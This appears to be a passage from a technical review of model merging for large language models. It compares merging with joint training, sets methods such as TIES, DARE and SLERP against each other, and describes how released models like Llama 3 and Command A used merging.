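The abstract's claim that merged models often generalise better than jointly trained ones is overstated. With plain addition, merged models did better only with six or eight specialists and the 64-billion-weight instruction-tuned model. The gain from merging fell from 18% at 24 billion weights to 9% at 64 billion, but merging still beat joint training because the gain from joint training fell further, from 18% to 5%. For pretrained models above 1 billion weights, joint training was far better on unseen tasks.

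The choice of method mattered little with eight specialists and the largest instruction-tuned model. Averaging, addition, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES all kept 93% on the specialists' own tasks. But on the pretrained 24-billion-weight model, addition kept 46% and averaging 27%. Wang and colleagues also found little difference between methods, about 2% or less, when merging eight specialists at 32 billion weights. Neither study included TSV-Merge or Iso-C, so they don't show whether the large advantage of these methods on CLIP holds for large language models with well-chosen coefficients.

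### Merging in released models

Developers of released models mostly describe simple forms of merging. Llama 3, as He and colleagues note, was made by averaging models trained with different settings, which is closer to a model soup than to adding skills. Cohere combined skills in Command A, its 2025 model for businesses. *Command A* (2025) reports that the company merged separately trained specialists by weighted averaging, chose the weights by manual search, and saw no significant gain from task vectors or spherical interpolation (SLERP). Cohere also trained the model on preferences between answers, so its final scores don't measure the effect of merging alone.

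SLERP follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. On complete models it should make little difference, because the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base model lie in almost the same direction from the origin. If the angle between them is 1°, the halfway point on the arc uses coefficients of 0.50002 instead of 0.5.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a more recent language model that a company built to run on its own servers. Its developers trained three specialists from one fine-tuned model, using reinforcement learning separately for following instructions, calling software functions and general requests. Long training in a single domain made the model noticeably worse on general benchmarks, so none of the specialists was fit to deploy. After trying TIES and joint reinforcement learning on instructions and function calls, the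 developers merged the three specialists with SLERP in two stages. One variant adds a short round of supervised fine-tuning after the merge.
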